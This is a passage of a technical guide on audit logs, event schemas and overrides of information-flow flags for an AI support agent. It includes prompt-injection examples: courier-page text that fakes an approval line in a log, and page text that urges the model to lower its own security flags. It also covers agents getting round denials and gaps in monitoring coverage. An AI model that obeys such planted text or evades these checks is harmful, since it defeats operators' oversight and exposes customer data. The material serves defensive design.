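*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) proves that signing a log can't show that the log is complete. Suppose a company claims that a person approved every email its agent sent, and the agent's log shows three approved emails. Those may be the only emails the agent sent, or it may also have sent an unapproved email without logging it. The log is identical in both cases, so no method that reads only the log can confirm the claim without risking a mistake. Signatures and hash chains don't help, because the missing email changes none of the signed entries. A witness, an outside party that keeps fingerprints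 of the log, doesn't help either if it receives only what the company submits.

The proof assumes that the company may omit actions but never invents them, and that the independent records are accurate. Under those assumptions, refuting a claim is much easier than confirming it. An auditor can refute it by finding one email from the agent that appears in the mail server's log but has no matching entry in a complete approval log. To confirm it, the auditor needs evidence that covers every email.

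The most direct remedy is to give calls only one way out. The company can give the mail server's password only to the gateway, a separate program that serves as the enforcement point, and block all outbound connections from the agent's machine except those to the gateway. Dai and colleagues confined 84 runs to a network whose only exit was a logging proxy, and no outside connection succeeded. A company should measure its coverage rather than assume it is complete. CNA reported in October 2026 that METR estimated only about 75 to 94 per cent of the traffic from OpenAI's internal agents was eligible for monitoring, counting only models that match or exceed GPT-5.5.

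Sequence numbers reveal some of the losses that happen after the recorder numbers an event. Agent Mesh gives each audit record a number that goes up by one, plus a random identifier for the process, because the count restarts whenever the process does. If records 41 and 43 reach the company's log store without 42, something lost or removed a record on the way. But an event that never reached the recorder has no number, and records missing from the end leave no gap, so after the crash in step 7, a log that ends at 43 doesn't show whether there was a 44. Whoever controls the recorder can also renumber the entries.

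### Reconciling the log with the mail server

Reconciliation compares two records of the same activity, event by event and in both directions. Suppose the support agent's log for one day contains 120 proposed emails, with 9 marked as denied, 110 as sent, and one as approved but with no recorded outcome because the process crashed. The mail server accepted 112 messages from the agent's account that day. The runtime gave each email an identifier before dispatch, so the company can match the two lists.

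| Result of the match | Emails | Possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Sent according to the log, and on the mail server | 108 | Normal operation |
| Sent according to the log, but not on the mail server | 2 | A failed delivery that the runtime recorded as a success, or a false record |
| Approved in the log with no outcome, and on the mail server | 1 | The email from step 6, sent before the crash |
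| On the mail server only | 3 | A call around the gateway, a lost record, or a person using the same account |

Comparing daily totals isn't enough, because missing entries on one side partly cancel missing entries on the other. Here the totals, 110 and 112, differ by only two, but six emails need an explanation. From the match, the company also knows not to resend the email from step 6.

Zhao and colleagues construct an example in which a signed log contains three emails, but the mail gateway shows a fourth from the same account. The agent may have sent it outside its logged path, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the account. They treat the question as undecidable until another record, such as the identity of the sending program, settles it. Giving the agent its own mail account would prevent much of this uncertainty.

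A mail server has no record of a denied email, so the second record to check against the runtime's log has to come from the model's side. A proxy between the runtime and the model can log each of the model's replies. If a reply proposes an email and the runtime's log has no ruling on it, either a record is missing or the call skipped the check. Some model providers also keep copies. Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's copies of 708 calls, and all of them exactly matched their own log.

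The method worked well in their tests. The researchers wrote the comparison rules before running three frameworks on GPT-5.5, then altered 66 of the resulting records. Comparing the records with the outside log exposed 64 of the alterations. On 84 unaltered records, the check for invented or changed content raised no false alarms, and the check for omissions correctly flagged 15 records in which SWE-agent had dropped calls. An earlier test flagged 37 of 115 unaltered records until the researchers added exceptions for text that frameworks legitimately write. A company will probably need to spend some time writing such exceptions for its own runtime. The tasks lasted at most seven minutes, so the results are weak evidence about agents that run for days.

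### Attesting the gateway

Reconciliation can't show which software made the rulings, but a company can use remote attestation to do so. A security chip or protected processor in the gateway's machine computes a hash of the program as it loads. The auditor supplies a new random number so that the company can't replay an old response. The hardware signs the hash and the random number with a key that never leaves it. The auditor then checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the version they reviewed.

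If the hash also covers the configuration, attestation can show that the gateway started with logging switched on, which would help with a runtime like Agent Mesh. It can't show that the reviewed program is free of bugs, that nobody has tampered with it in memory since it loaded, or that every call passes through the gateway. A company could attest a sound gateway and send mail by another route, so an auditor still needs the mail server's log.

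### Log injection

Log injection is an attack in which text from outside imitates or breaks the records around it. In a plain text log, each line is usually one record. Suppose the courier's page contains text that the model copies into the subject of its email, and that text includes a line break:

```
10:42:07 DENIED send_email subject=Your parcel
10:42:08 ALLOWED send_email approved_by=operator
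```

The enforcement point made only one decision here, the denial. The second line is the rest of the subject, but a person or program reading the log would probably mistake it for an approval.

Structured encoding prevents this. The JSON format puts text in quotation marks and writes a line break inside it as the two characters `\n`, so the record stays in one piece:

```
{"ruling": "deny", "tool": "send_email",
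 "untrusted": {"subject": "Your parcel\n10:42:08 ALLOWED send_email approved_by=operator"}}
```

A JSON library has to encode the record. If a program builds the record by joining strings instead, a quotation mark in the subject can end the field early and start a new one. Solace warns that user names, tool names and agent names can contain text that a user controls. Agent Mesh logs a warning at startup if its output isn't JSON, because a plain text or CSV format could let an attacker insert line breaks or fake fields. The same problem can return if another program later converts the JSON to plain text.

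Encoding keeps the record intact, but a reader also needs to know which parts to trust. In the example, only the enforcement point fills in the ruling, and everything from outside goes in a field marked as untrusted. OpenShell omits outside text from some records. When a separate inspection service causes a denial, OpenShell logs a reason built from its own configuration and a validated code instead of copying the service's free text. This is safer for the log, but the company must keep the original text elsewhere if an investigator may need it.

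Neither measure fully protects a language model that reads the log. An instruction in the subject field to ignore the denial is still a prompt injection, even if the JSON is encoded correctly. A company that uses an AI agent to search its logs should therefore not give the agent tools that can change them.

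## Designing the event schema

An event schema defines the fields in an audit record, their types and their allowed values. Without one, the enforcement point might write "denied", the approval screen "rejected" and the recovery code "blocked", and a search for one word would miss the other two. A program can also use the schema to reject a malformed record as soon as the runtime writes it, while a developer can still fix the fault.

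*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes an event schema for agents. It is an individual draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, and has no formal standing. The IETF says such drafts should be cited only as "work in progress". The latest version, from 19 August 2026, expires in February 2027. The draft is still a useful example because it is specific enough to show where a schema can go wrong.

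### The envelope

The envelope is the group of fields that every record has, whatever the event. The support agent's runtime could use these:

- `schema_version`: the version of the schema that the record follows
- `record_id`: a unique identifier
- `event_type`: one value from a fixed list
- `session_id` and `sequence`: the session, and the record's position in it
- `occurred_at` and `recorded_at`: when the event happened, and when the recorder wrote it down
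- `agent`: the agent's identifier and software version
- `recorded_by`: the component that wrote the record
- `parent_id`: the record of the event that led to this one

Sharif's first version, from March, had eleven mandatory fields, and the August version has twelve. The mandatory fields include neither a schema version nor a sequence number. Instead, each record contains the ID of the previous record. If records disappear, the broken link reveals the loss, but not how many are missing.

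The link to the previous record is also different from `parent_id` in the list above. When an agent runs two calls at once, the record just before a result may belong to the other call, so Sharif's format needs a second link from a tool's response to its call.

The two times can differ noticeably. In Sharif's sample trail, the record of an agent's £500 payment has a time of 14:00:00.320 and a duration of 890 milliseconds, and it is labelled as written after the payment finished. The recorder must therefore have written it almost a second after the time shown. That delay is harmless here, but with only one timestamp, a record added a day later would look the same.

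### Event types

The events that a runtime should record fit into twelve types, each with its own fields on top of the envelope.

| Event type | Type-specific fields |
|---|---|
| `tool.requested` | Tool and full arguments, as the model proposed them |
| `tool.ruled` | Ruling (allow, deny or ask), reason code, policy version, matched rule, flag values |
| `tool.started` | The exact request that the runtime is about to send |
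| `tool.finished` | Outcome (success, failure, timeout or unknown) and the result |
| `approval.requested` | The person asked and the content of the screen |
| `approval.answered` | The person and the answer (approve, refuse or none) |
| `flag.changed` | The flag, its old and new values, and who or what changed it |
| `policy.changed` | Old and new versions, and who made the change |
| `work.delegated` | The receiving agent, with the authority and flags passed on |
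| `runtime.started` | Hashes of the software and its configuration |
| `runtime.stopped` | The reason |
| `runtime.recovered` | The checkpoint used and the last record found |

Sharif has seven event types: tool call, tool response, decision, delegation, escalation, error and lifecycle. The denied email would be a decision, and asking the operator would be an escalation. The operator's answer has no type of its own and goes into an optional override object on another record. Raising and lowering a flag also have no type. A runtime could record a flag change as a "configuration change" in a lifecycle record, but an investigator would then have to separate flag changes from all other settings changes.

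Microsoft took the opposite approach in its Agent Event schema for Sentinel, a security monitoring product. The schema leaves the event type as free text, on the grounds that agents can perform "a vast number of actions". This is reasonable for Sentinel, which has to accept logs from many vendors' agents. A company that writes its own runtime knows what events it can produce, so it can use a fixed list of types. Adding a type then requires a new schema version, but that little extra work is worthwhile if it makes someone decide what fields the new event needs.

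### Separate records for one call

If a runtime writes a separate record for each stage of a tool call, each record stays as the recorder first wrote it. A single record per call, filled in as the call proceeds, would be easier to read, but each update would overwrite evidence, and an append-only log wouldn't allow the updates.

In the running example, records 1 to 15 cover the session's start, three tool calls with four records each, and two flag changes. Record 16 is the request to send the email, and 17 is the denial. Records 18 and 19 are the approval request and the operator's answer, 20 is a new ruling that allows the email, and 21 marks the start of the send. No result follows because the process crashed. If each call had only one record, an empty result field could also mean that the email never left.

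Sharif added the twelfth mandatory field, `record_phase`, because the first version let a runtime write its record after the action had finished, and such a record is no evidence that a policy check came first. The field declares whether the recorder wrote the record before, during or after the action. Denied and escalated decisions must have a record from before execution. In systems that EU law classes as high-risk, any action that changes outside data, such as sending a message, must have one too.

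The format still uses one outcome field for both rulings and results. Its five values are success, failure, timeout, denied and escalated. "Success" normally means that the action completed as intended, but in a record written before execution it means only that the agent may proceed. Sharif's own sample mixes up the two by labeling the record of a sanctions check as written before execution, even though it includes the check's duration of 145 milliseconds, which could be known only after the check finished. Giving `tool.ruled` and `tool.finished` separate lists of values avoids this confusion.

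The extra records take little space. Sharif estimates that an agent producing 10,000 records a day needs 10 to 20 MB of storage a day, before compression.

### Fixed values and required fields

Investigators can count and filter fixed values, while free text needs interpretation and lets an attacker plant misleading words. Some events fit none of the fixed values, so the Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework (OCSF), a vendor-neutral format for security logs, includes a value for "other". According to Tenzir's *Security Control*, part of a security software company's documentation, a control's action can be allowed, denied, observed or modified, each with a number. The number 99 means "other", and the original term goes into a separate text field. A company should check how often 99 appears, because an action often recorded as "other" probably needs its own value.

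Sharif takes a similar approach to the reasons for a denial. The draft has nine codes, such as one for a revoked agent identity, and a runtime may add its own codes with a prefix. None of the nine covers an email blocked because of what the session had read, so the support agent's runtime would have to add one. A denial is also valid without a reason.

Whether to require a field depends on the event type. For example, a policy version is essential in a ruling but pointless in a stop record. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, which defines shared field names for traces of AI agents, has four requirement levels for fields: required, conditionally required, recommended and opt-in. When a program invokes an agent, only the operation name and model provider are always required. Microsoft's schema has seven mandatory fields, but none identifies the agent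 or the session, so a record could satisfy the schema and still be nearly useless to an investigator.

A missing value is particularly risky for security flags. If a ruling lists only the flags that are true, a missing "private data" flag could mean that the session had read no private data, or that this version of the runtime didn't have the flag yet. The record should therefore list every flag the runtime supports, including those with the value `false`.

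A program should validate every record against these rules, because people miss mistakes. Sharif requires session identifiers in a standard format called UUID version 4, but the identifier in the sample trail begins with "sess-29mar", so it would fail the draft's validation.

### The order of concurrent events

Timestamps can put events in the wrong order when they come from different machines. Suppose a session has already read a customer's records, and the model's next reply contains two tool calls, one to fetch the courier's page and one to send an email. The gateway allows the email before the page arrives, which is correct because only one flag is set at that point. The page arrives at 10:42:06.900. The gateway's clock is 80 milliseconds fast, so it stamps its earlier decision 10:42:06.950. When the log is sorted by time, the gateway appears to have allowed an email it should have blocked.

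Better clocks reduce this problem but don't remove it. Sharif requires an alert only when a clock drifts by more than 100 milliseconds, but an approval and the payment it allows are 10 milliseconds apart in the sample trail.

Within one gateway, the sequence number records the order of rulings and flag changes, whatever the clocks show. The gateway reads the flags, makes the ruling and assigns the number in one step that no flag change can interrupt, so the ruling gets a lower number than any flag change that follows it. The policy depends on the order in which the enforcement point acted, and the numbers preserve that order.

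When several machines each number their own records, they can coordinate the numbers with a logical clock. Each machine keeps a counter, adds one for every event and includes the current value in every message it sends. A machine that receives a message sets its counter to one more than the larger of its own value and the one it received. An event that could have caused another then always has a lower number. Unrelated events can also have lower and higher numbers, so an investigator still needs the parent links to see which event led to which.

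Sharif avoids the question by banning branches within a session. If an agent splits into parallel paths, each path needs its own session, and a delegation record in the original session must refer to the new one. The draft lists no delegation field for that reference, but a runtime may add one. The support agent's runtime would also have to copy the session's flags to each parallel path, as it must when it delegates work.

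### The record of the denied email

Record 17, the denial in step 4, could look like this, with the hashes and identifiers shortened:

```json
{
  "schema_version": "1.1",
  "record_id": "rec-17",
  "event_type": "tool.ruled",
  "session_id": "ses-5501",
  "sequence": 17,
  "occurred_at": "2026-12-01T10:42:07.318Z",
  "recorded_at": "2026-12-01T10:42:07.321Z",
  "agent": {"id": "support-agent", "version": "2.4.0"},
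  "recorded_by": "gateway-1",
  "parent_id": "rec-16",
  "tool": "send_email",
  "arguments_sha256": "5d0c…",
  "ruling": "deny",
  "reason_code": "EXTERNAL_SEND_FLAGGED_SESSION",
  "policy": {
    "id": "outbound-email",
    "version": "14",
    "sha256": "b81e…",
    "matched_rule": "external-send-flagged"
  },
  "rule_inputs": {
    "recipient_external": true,
    "flags": {
      "untrusted_content": {"value": true, "set_by": "rec-10"},
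      "private_data": {"value": true, "set_by": "rec-15"}
    }
  },
  "untrusted": {
    "to": ["claims@courier-desk.example"],
    "subject": "Your parcel"
  }
}
```

`rule_inputs` contains the values of the rule's three conditions, so an auditor with version 14 of the policy can reapply the rule and check that it gives the same ruling. The policy's hash shows whether the auditor has the right text, in case someone edited version 14 without changing its number. Each flag links to the record that raised it, so `rec-10` leads to the courier's page.

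The body of the email is in record 16. Sharif would keep the address and subject out of the log too, because the draft prohibits raw inputs and outputs in audit records. The records may contain only hashes of them, and any original text goes in a separate store under the same record ID.

The following query finds emails sent after the same rule had denied one in the same session. It assumes the log store has turned the nested fields into columns.

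```sql
SELECT d.session_id,
       d.sequence AS denied,
       s.sequence AS sent,
       d.arguments_sha256 = s.arguments_sha256 AS unchanged
FROM events d
JOIN events s ON s.session_id = d.session_id
             AND s.sequence > d.sequence
WHERE d.event_type = 'tool.ruled'
  AND d.ruling = 'deny'
  AND d.matched_rule = 'external-send-flagged'
  AND s.event_type = 'tool.started'
  AND s.tool = 'send_email';
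```

For the running example, the query returns session `ses-5501`, with record 17 as the denial and record 21 as the send. The investigator can then open records 18 to 20 to see who approved the email. The last column shows whether someone edited the denied email before it was sent. The query would miss an agent that got around the denial with a different tool, such as a script, so an investigator should also run it without the final condition.

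### Canonical serialization

Comparing hashes works only if both components turn the same arguments into the same bytes. JSON doesn't guarantee this. These two records have the same fields and values:

```
{"ruling":"deny","sequence":17}
{"sequence": 17, "ruling": "deny"}
```

The first is 31 bytes long and the second 34, so their SHA-256 hashes differ. A database that parses a record and writes it out again can easily cause such a change, and an auditor who checks the hash would wrongly suspect tampering.

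Canonical serialization is a fixed way of turning a record into bytes. RFC 8785, the JSON Canonicalization Scheme, removes the spaces between elements, sorts the fields by name at every level, and sets one way of writing each number and each special character. It turns both records above into the first. Sharif requires this scheme and prohibits any other. By the draft's estimate, canonicalization takes about 0.1 milliseconds per record, which is ten times as long as computing the hash but far less than a typical tool call takes.

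The scheme treats every number as a 64-bit floating-point value, which represents every whole number exactly only up to about nine quadrillion. Greptime's *How OpenTelemetry Traces LLM Calls, Agent Reasoning, and MCP Tools* (2026) mentions that OpenTelemetry's transfer format counts time in nanoseconds since 1970. That count is now about 200 times that limit, so two different times within about 256 nanoseconds of each other can become the same number. A schema should therefore store such large values as text.

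CBOR, a binary format with a data model close to JSON's, represents whole numbers of up to 64 bits exactly. It stores a SHA-256 hash as 32 raw bytes plus a two-byte header, where JSON needs 66 characters. The small record above takes 23 bytes. Plain CBOR isn't canonical either, since a program may write 17 in one byte or two. The deterministic encoding rules in RFC 8949 require the shortest form and a fixed order of fields. They still encode 17 and 17.0 differently unless the schema specifies one, while canonical JSON writes both as 17.

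Canonical JSON is probably the better choice for the support agent, because the agent's records are small and an outside auditor can read them without special software. Deterministic CBOR suits devices with little storage or logs that consist mostly of hashes and other binary data.

Neither format treats differently written values as equal, even when they mean the same thing. The times `10:42:07Z` and `11:42:07+01:00` are the same instant but different text, and Sharif allows both forms, so the schema has to specify one. Keeping the exact bytes that the recorder hashed is also sensible, because an auditor can then check the hash without relying on canonicalization software.

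### Changing the schema

A runtime's event schema will change while its old records are still needed as evidence. For example, version 1.37 of OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI replaced the field `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`, according to Greptime, so a search for the new name misses every older record. OpenTelemetry tells existing software to keep using the old names until an administrator changes a setting, and then to send only the new ones. A company that has changed the setting on only some of its services can therefore have both names in its logs for the same period.

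The company should leave the old records unchanged, because rewriting them to match the new schema would change their hashes and replace what the runtime wrote with somebody's later interpretation. It can translate them when it reads them, using a query that checks for the new field and falls back on the old one. This requires keeping every old version of the schema for as long as the records that use it.

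Adding an optional field is safe if older software ignores fields it doesn't recognize. Adding a value to a fixed list is riskier. If version 1.2 adds the ruling "allow with changes", an older report that counts everything other than "deny" as allowed will be wrong without raising an error. Software that reads an unknown ruling should report it as unknown. The hardest change to notice is a new meaning under an old name. If a "private data" flag first covers all customer records and later only payment details, it needs a new name, because otherwise the records would not show the difference.

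A new mandatory field makes older records invalid unless the validator checks them against the schema version they follow. In Sharif's draft, a correct record from March fails the August rules because it has no `record_phase`. The format also has no schema version field, so a validator can't distinguish an old record from a defective new one.

### Existing schemas

None of the published schemas covers everything the support agent's runtime needs to record.

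OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI are the most natural starting point for many developers, because their tools may already produce traces, but the conventions are unfinished. Wang (2026) reports in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that the project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026, with the status "Development", and had made no official release there by 21 August. A June copy of the repository's front page still had "TODO" in place of the schema's address.

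The conventions describe tool calls well, with optional fields for the arguments and the result. But as the newsletter of the company TinyFish points out, they have no field for whether a policy permitted the call or a person approved it. A Microsoft library and a draft proposal to OpenTelemetry address part of this gap, though neither would record the operator's approval. The library adds guardrail checks to a trace as separate steps, and its JavaScript version records the target, the decision and the policy. The proposal would add fields for the detection rule that fired, its severity and the action taken.

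Those fields wouldn't solve the sampling problem. If a sampler decides at the start of an operation, a company can't set it to keep all denials, because the ruling doesn't exist yet. OpenTelemetry lists the operation, the provider, the model, and the server's address and port as useful fields for such a sampler. A company could turn sampling off, but OpenTelemetry wasn't designed for audit records. According to a proposal to OpenTelemetry (2024) for a group on audit logging, the subject was outside the project's scope. A prototype by MJarmo (2026) for a separate audit log interface was still labeled "do not merge" in May.

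OCSF is much closer to what an audit trail needs. Version 1.8.0, from March 2026, added a profile for AI operations, according to AWS's *OCSF Achieves ITU Support*. A profile is a set of fields that can be added to several kinds of event, as Splunk's *Elevating Security* explains. The AI profile has only two fields, one for the model and one for the message's context, as Tenzir's *AI Operation* shows. The context holds details such as the session, the AI's role and the number of tokens, according to Tenzir's *Message Context*, but has no field for a ruling.

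The ruling goes into OCSF's Security Control profile, which has fields for the action, the policy and the outcome of an authorisation. The gateway could record the denied email as an API event that uses both this profile and the AI profile, with the action "denied" and the outcome "blocked". The mail server would use OCSF's email event, which accepts the Security Control profile but not the AI profile. lmodel's *AiOperationProfile*, a conversion of the schema to another format, lists only API, data store and process events for the AI profile. The two records would therefore need a shared message identifier to link them.

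OCSF has no action for "ask a person", so the gateway would have to use 99 ("Other"). It has an "approved" outcome, but the example given is a properly completed form, which is quite different from an operator overriding a denial. OCSF also has no field for session flags, so they would have to go into `unmapped`, which holds data that the schema doesn't define.

*AOS tracing with OCSF*, a page by the software security nonprofit OWASP, puts most agent-specific details of OWASP's Agent Observability Standard (AOS) under `unmapped.aos`. Existing security tools can then store the events without any change, but OCSF doesn't check the details stored there. The page's three sample events each put the session identifier in a different place, so a search for one session would have to look in all three places. The samples contain no ruling or approval, though each includes a short text with the model's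 reasoning.

Microsoft's Agent Event schema is at version 0.1.0. It has separate fields for the model's temperature and other generation settings, but none for a ruling, a policy or an approval.

| Schema | Status | Ruling and policy | Human approval | Session flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenTelemetry's AI conventions | In development, no release by August 2026 | No field | No field | No field |
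| OCSF 1.8.0 | Released March 2026 | Security Control profile | No exact match | No field |
| OWASP's AOS | Extends OCSF | None in the samples | None in the samples | None in the samples |
| Microsoft's Agent Event | Version 0.1.0 | No field | No field | No field |
| Agent Audit Trail | Individual draft, expires February 2027 | Decision record, optional policy reference | Optional override object | No field |

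Sharif's draft may not become the standard even if the IETF adopts one. *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) proposes another format, and *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) addresses how to audit agents that pass tasks to one another. An IETF meeting request, *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, still lists a data model for records among the field's needs.

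For now, a company should define its own schema for the original records and send a converted copy to its security team in OCSF. The team can search for denials involving the support agent alongside logins and firewall events. Each original record can include the trace identifier, so an engineer can open the matching trace if the sampler kept it. The company must keep the originals as evidence because OCSF has no standard field for the flag values that explain the denial.

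## How a manual override of a security flag works

A security flag may block an action the company wants, such as the support agent's email to the courier. The runtime then has to let a person approve that email without giving up the protection.

### Why flags only rise

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft design that gives every piece of data two labels. One shows whether the data is secret, and the other shows whether an outsider could have written it. When the agent combines two pieces of data, the result gets the more restrictive label of each kind, so secret data mixed with public data is secret, and untrusted data mixed with trusted data is untrusted.

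The support agent's flags work the same way. They are the union of the labels of everything the session has read:

```
After the ticket:             { }
After the courier's page:     { untrusted content }
After the customer records:   { untrusted content, private data }
```

Once both flags are in the set, the rule denies any email to people outside the company for the rest of the session, because the set is updated by union, which never removes a flag. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) proves for a similar design that further reading can't clear such a block. The flags also have to survive a restart, or a crash would clear them.

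The enforcement point has to check the flags that a call would set as well as those already set. Kravchenko and colleagues give the example of a tool that reads a confidential ledger and emails it to an outsider in one call. If the runtime checks only the flags set before the call, it allows the call and sets the new flag after the tool has sent the ledger.

Unlabelled tools are another weak point. Microsoft includes FIDES in its Agent Framework as an experimental feature, and by default treats the output of an unlabelled tool as untrusted but public. Only the "untrusted" label is a secure default, though Microsoft describes both that way. If a developer forgot to label the customer database, the session would never get its "private data" flag, and the support agent's rule would allow the email. APPA treats a missing label as unknown and blocks any action that depends on it until a registered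 function supplies the label, which is safer for a rule like this.

### False alarms

The flags record what the session has read, not what is in the email. Suppose a support agent reads on the courier's page that a parcel will arrive on Tuesday and needs to email only that date to the customer expecting it. The rule denies the email because the customer's address is outside the company. It will also deny every other outside email in that session.

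*AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) measured how often such rules stop legitimate tasks in CaMeL, an earlier defence that also tracks labels. The simulated banking tasks contained no attacks, so any failure the rules caused came from a false alarm or its side effects. With GPT-5.2, CaMeL completed 32 of 48 runs with its policy checks off and 18 of 48 with them on, so failures nearly doubled. The exact figures are uncertain because there were only 16 different tasks.

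In Microsoft's version, a team whose agent often fails can stop all blocking with one setting, while the labels continue to accumulate. Microsoft intends the setting for trying out a configuration, but nothing prevents a frustrated team from leaving blocking off.

A better remedy is to give the agent a way to proceed after a denial. When APPA blocks a call, it lists steps that could clear the block, such as asking a particular person. When Kravchenko and colleagues removed these lists from an agent running on GPT-5.6 Luna, the share of office tasks it completed fell from about 88% to 35%. No attack succeeded with or without the lists, so including them did not reduce measured security.

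One of those steps avoids the flag. The agent opens a temporary branch of the conversation, reads the web page there, and brings back only values of a fixed form, such as a date or one item from a list of delivery statuses. The page's text never enters the main session. A malicious page can still cause the branch to return a false status, so the company has to decide whether to trust the value. The method also excludes free text, including email addresses, so a person still has to make an exception if the support agent needs the courier's email address from the page.

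### Four exits

A company can make that exception in four ways, which differ mainly in how much else they allow. Suppose that after the denial in step 4, the agent proposes nine more emails to outside addresses in the same session, and reads a second web page just before the last four.

| Exit | What changes | Later emails freed |
|---|---|---|
| Waive the rule for one action | Nothing except the ruling on this email | None |
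| Relabel one piece of data | The courier's page counts as trusted | 5 |
| Clear the flag for the session | The session counts as free of untrusted content | 9 |
| Change the policy | The rule itself | 9, and those in every other session |

Relabelling the page frees only five emails because reading the second page raises the flag again. The number depends on what else the agent has read in the session. A stricter runtime would also label the ticket as untrusted because a customer wrote it, and relabelling the page would then free no emails. The new label should apply only to the version of the page that somebody checked.

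The company should avoid clearing the flag for the current session. The courier's page is still in the prompt, along with any instructions hidden in it, so a cleared flag would be inaccurate. If the company wants an unflagged session, it should start a new one without the page. LLMbda, a small programming language for agents designed by Garby and colleagues, works this way. A conversation loses its label only after the `clear` command empties it.

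When a rule is wrong, it is better to change the policy than to keep overriding the flag. For example, if the company's couriers need customers' phone numbers every day, the company can write a narrow exception for known couriers, review it and give the policy a new version number, so that an operator doesn't have to approve the same email forty times a week.

### Endorsement and declassification

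Relabelling can change either of the two labels. Endorsement is the decision to treat untrusted data as trusted, as when the operator marks the courier's page as trusted. Declassification is the decision to release secret data, as when the operator decides that the courier may have the customer's phone number.

The support agent's rule blocks the email only when both flags are set, so either decision would let it through. An operator who endorses the page vouches that it contains no attack, which would also satisfy a separate rule against issuing refunds after reading untrusted content. An operator who only releases the phone number has not vouched for the page, so the refund rule still applies. The operator should change only the label they have checked.

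In LLMbda, endorsement can't remove a secrecy label, so a password endorsed as trusted is still labelled secret. Garby and colleagues proved this with the proof checker Lean. That guarantee wouldn't protect the customer here, because the support agent's rule guards private data only while the session is also flagged as untrusted. Endorsing the page therefore releases the customer's details even though the "private data" flag stays set. A company that combines flags in this way should treat every endorsement as a possible disclosure.

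Endorsement is safest when the data can take only a few values. If the runtime endorses only items from a fixed list of n values, an attacker who controls the choice can pass at most log₂ n bits, or three bits for a list of eight delivery statuses. Garby and colleagues suggest this restriction, though they haven't formally proved the bound. It can't help with an email address, which has too many possible values. Their test agent endorsed account numbers that it read in untrusted files, which they justify by the user's request to pay the bill in the file. Endorsement by the support agent is harder to justify, because a customer who asks about a missing parcel hasn't asked anyone to trust an address on a linked page.

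Their experiments suggest that endorsement makes an agent somewhat more useful. On the banking tasks, the agent completed 36 of 48 runs with endorsement and 30 without it on Qwen3.7-plus, and 31 with it and 26 without on MiMo-v2.5, but the uncertainty ranges overlap widely. No attack succeeded on either model, with or without endorsement. Two attacks succeeded on GPT-5.2, which they tested only with endorsement. In this agent, a planner wrote the endorsements before reading any outside data, which is much easier than having an operator decide after the fact.

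### A release for one exact email

Zhang (2026), in *Agent libOS*, describes a research runtime with a carefully limited version of the narrowest exit. A person approves a single release of labelled data, and the labels stay as they were. The release is valid only while all of these details still match:

| Detail | What the match rules out |
|---|---|
| The process and operation that asked | The same email from another session or a sub-agent |
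| The destination and its current trust entry | A different recipient, or one whose entry has changed |
| A hash of the exact payload | Edited text |
| The versions of the source data | A customer record updated since the approval |
| The labels on the payload | An email that has picked up a new label |
| A hash of the document that limits the task | An approval given under different limits |
| A deadline and a single use | A late or repeated send |

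The support agent's runtime should include its policy version too, so that an approval given under version 14 doesn't carry over to version 15. With that addition, the release works as follows:

1. The enforcement point puts the proposed email into canonical form, computes its hash and finds the data it came from.
2. It shows the email to the operator, who approves it.
3. In one database transaction, it reserves the release and records that it intends to send the email.
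4. Immediately before sending, it checks every detail again.
5. It sends the email and marks the release as used.

If the runtime can confirm that sending never began, it may restore the release. It can't confirm this after a crash like the one in step 7 of the running example, so the release counts as used and the runtime doesn't resend the email automatically.

Suppose the operator approves the email with hash `5d0c…`, which contains the customer's phone number. The model then adds the home address, which changes the hash to `a914…`. The second check finds no match, so the enforcement point denies the email and the operator has to decide again. Any change to the payload, even an added comma, has this effect.

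The runtime should keep the approved call and send it unchanged, because asking the model to write the email again would soon become annoying. Zhang's runtime resumes the original call after the approval, and APPA locks the call, collects the approvals and sends it in one step. If the operator edits the text on the approval screen, the release has to contain the hash of the edited version.

The hash covers only what is in the call. If the email links to a shared document, someone can change the document after the approval without affecting the hash. The company could require attachments instead of links in any email that needs a release. Hidden recipients are easier to handle because Zhang requires an operation to declare every actual recipient, which would include anyone blind-copied.

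Approval is only one of several conditions for an override. In Agent libOS, an operator can't give the agent a permission it lacks. Permanently lowering a label requires a separate administrator right, which the model's memory tools can't request.

### Keeping the override out of the agent's hands

If the model had a tool for lowering flags, text on the courier's page could tell it to use that tool. LLMbda has a rule that makes such a request useless. Every step of a program runs in a context, and the context has a label that records what influenced the decision to take that step. An endorsement combines this label with the one requested:

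```
Trusted context:     { } ∪ { }            = { }
Untrusted context:   { } ∪ { untrusted }  = { untrusted }
```

In the second case, the endorsement runs without an error but removes no label. The result depends only on the label of the context, not on who wrote the code.

From step 2 onwards, everything the support agent's model produces comes from an untrusted context, including any request to lower the flag and any message that the operator has already agreed. The override therefore has to reach the enforcement point by a route the agent can't use. Approval by email reply would be unsafe because the support agent can send email. An approval page would also be unsafe if the agent has a browser logged in as the operator.

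A sound design handles approvals in a separate service that the agent can't access. The operator logs in with a hardware key, the service signs the operator's answer together with the hash of the email, and the enforcement point checks the signature. Kravchenko and colleagues prove a similar property for APPA, where nothing the model writes can forge an approval, widen an approver's authority or alter the hash of the call.

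The agent can also influence the person's decision through the approval screen. The enforcement point should build that screen from the actual call and its own records, not the model's summary, and mark outside text as untrusted. The screen also has to show enough for the person to judge the call. Microsoft's version shows the name of the tool and the label that caused the block, and Microsoft concedes that "Approvals are coarse".

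An early mistaken endorsement can defeat the LLMbda rule. If somebody wrongly endorses the courier's page, code that the model builds from the page runs in a context that looks trusted, so that code's own endorsements take effect. Garby and colleagues propose a permanent mark on endorsed data and a check that prevents marked data from being endorsed again. A runtime with simple flags could copy this by giving each flag a third value, "lowered by a person". Strict rules could treat that value as if the flag were still raised, and an investigator could distinguish it from a flag that nobody raised.

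### The override record

The operator's answer is record 19 in the running example. Without the envelope fields, it could look like this:

```json
{
  "event_type": "approval.answered",
  "answer": "approve",
  "person": {"id": "op-212", "login": "hardware-key", "signature": "MEUC…"},
  "rule_waived": {
    "policy": "outbound-email",
    "version": "14",
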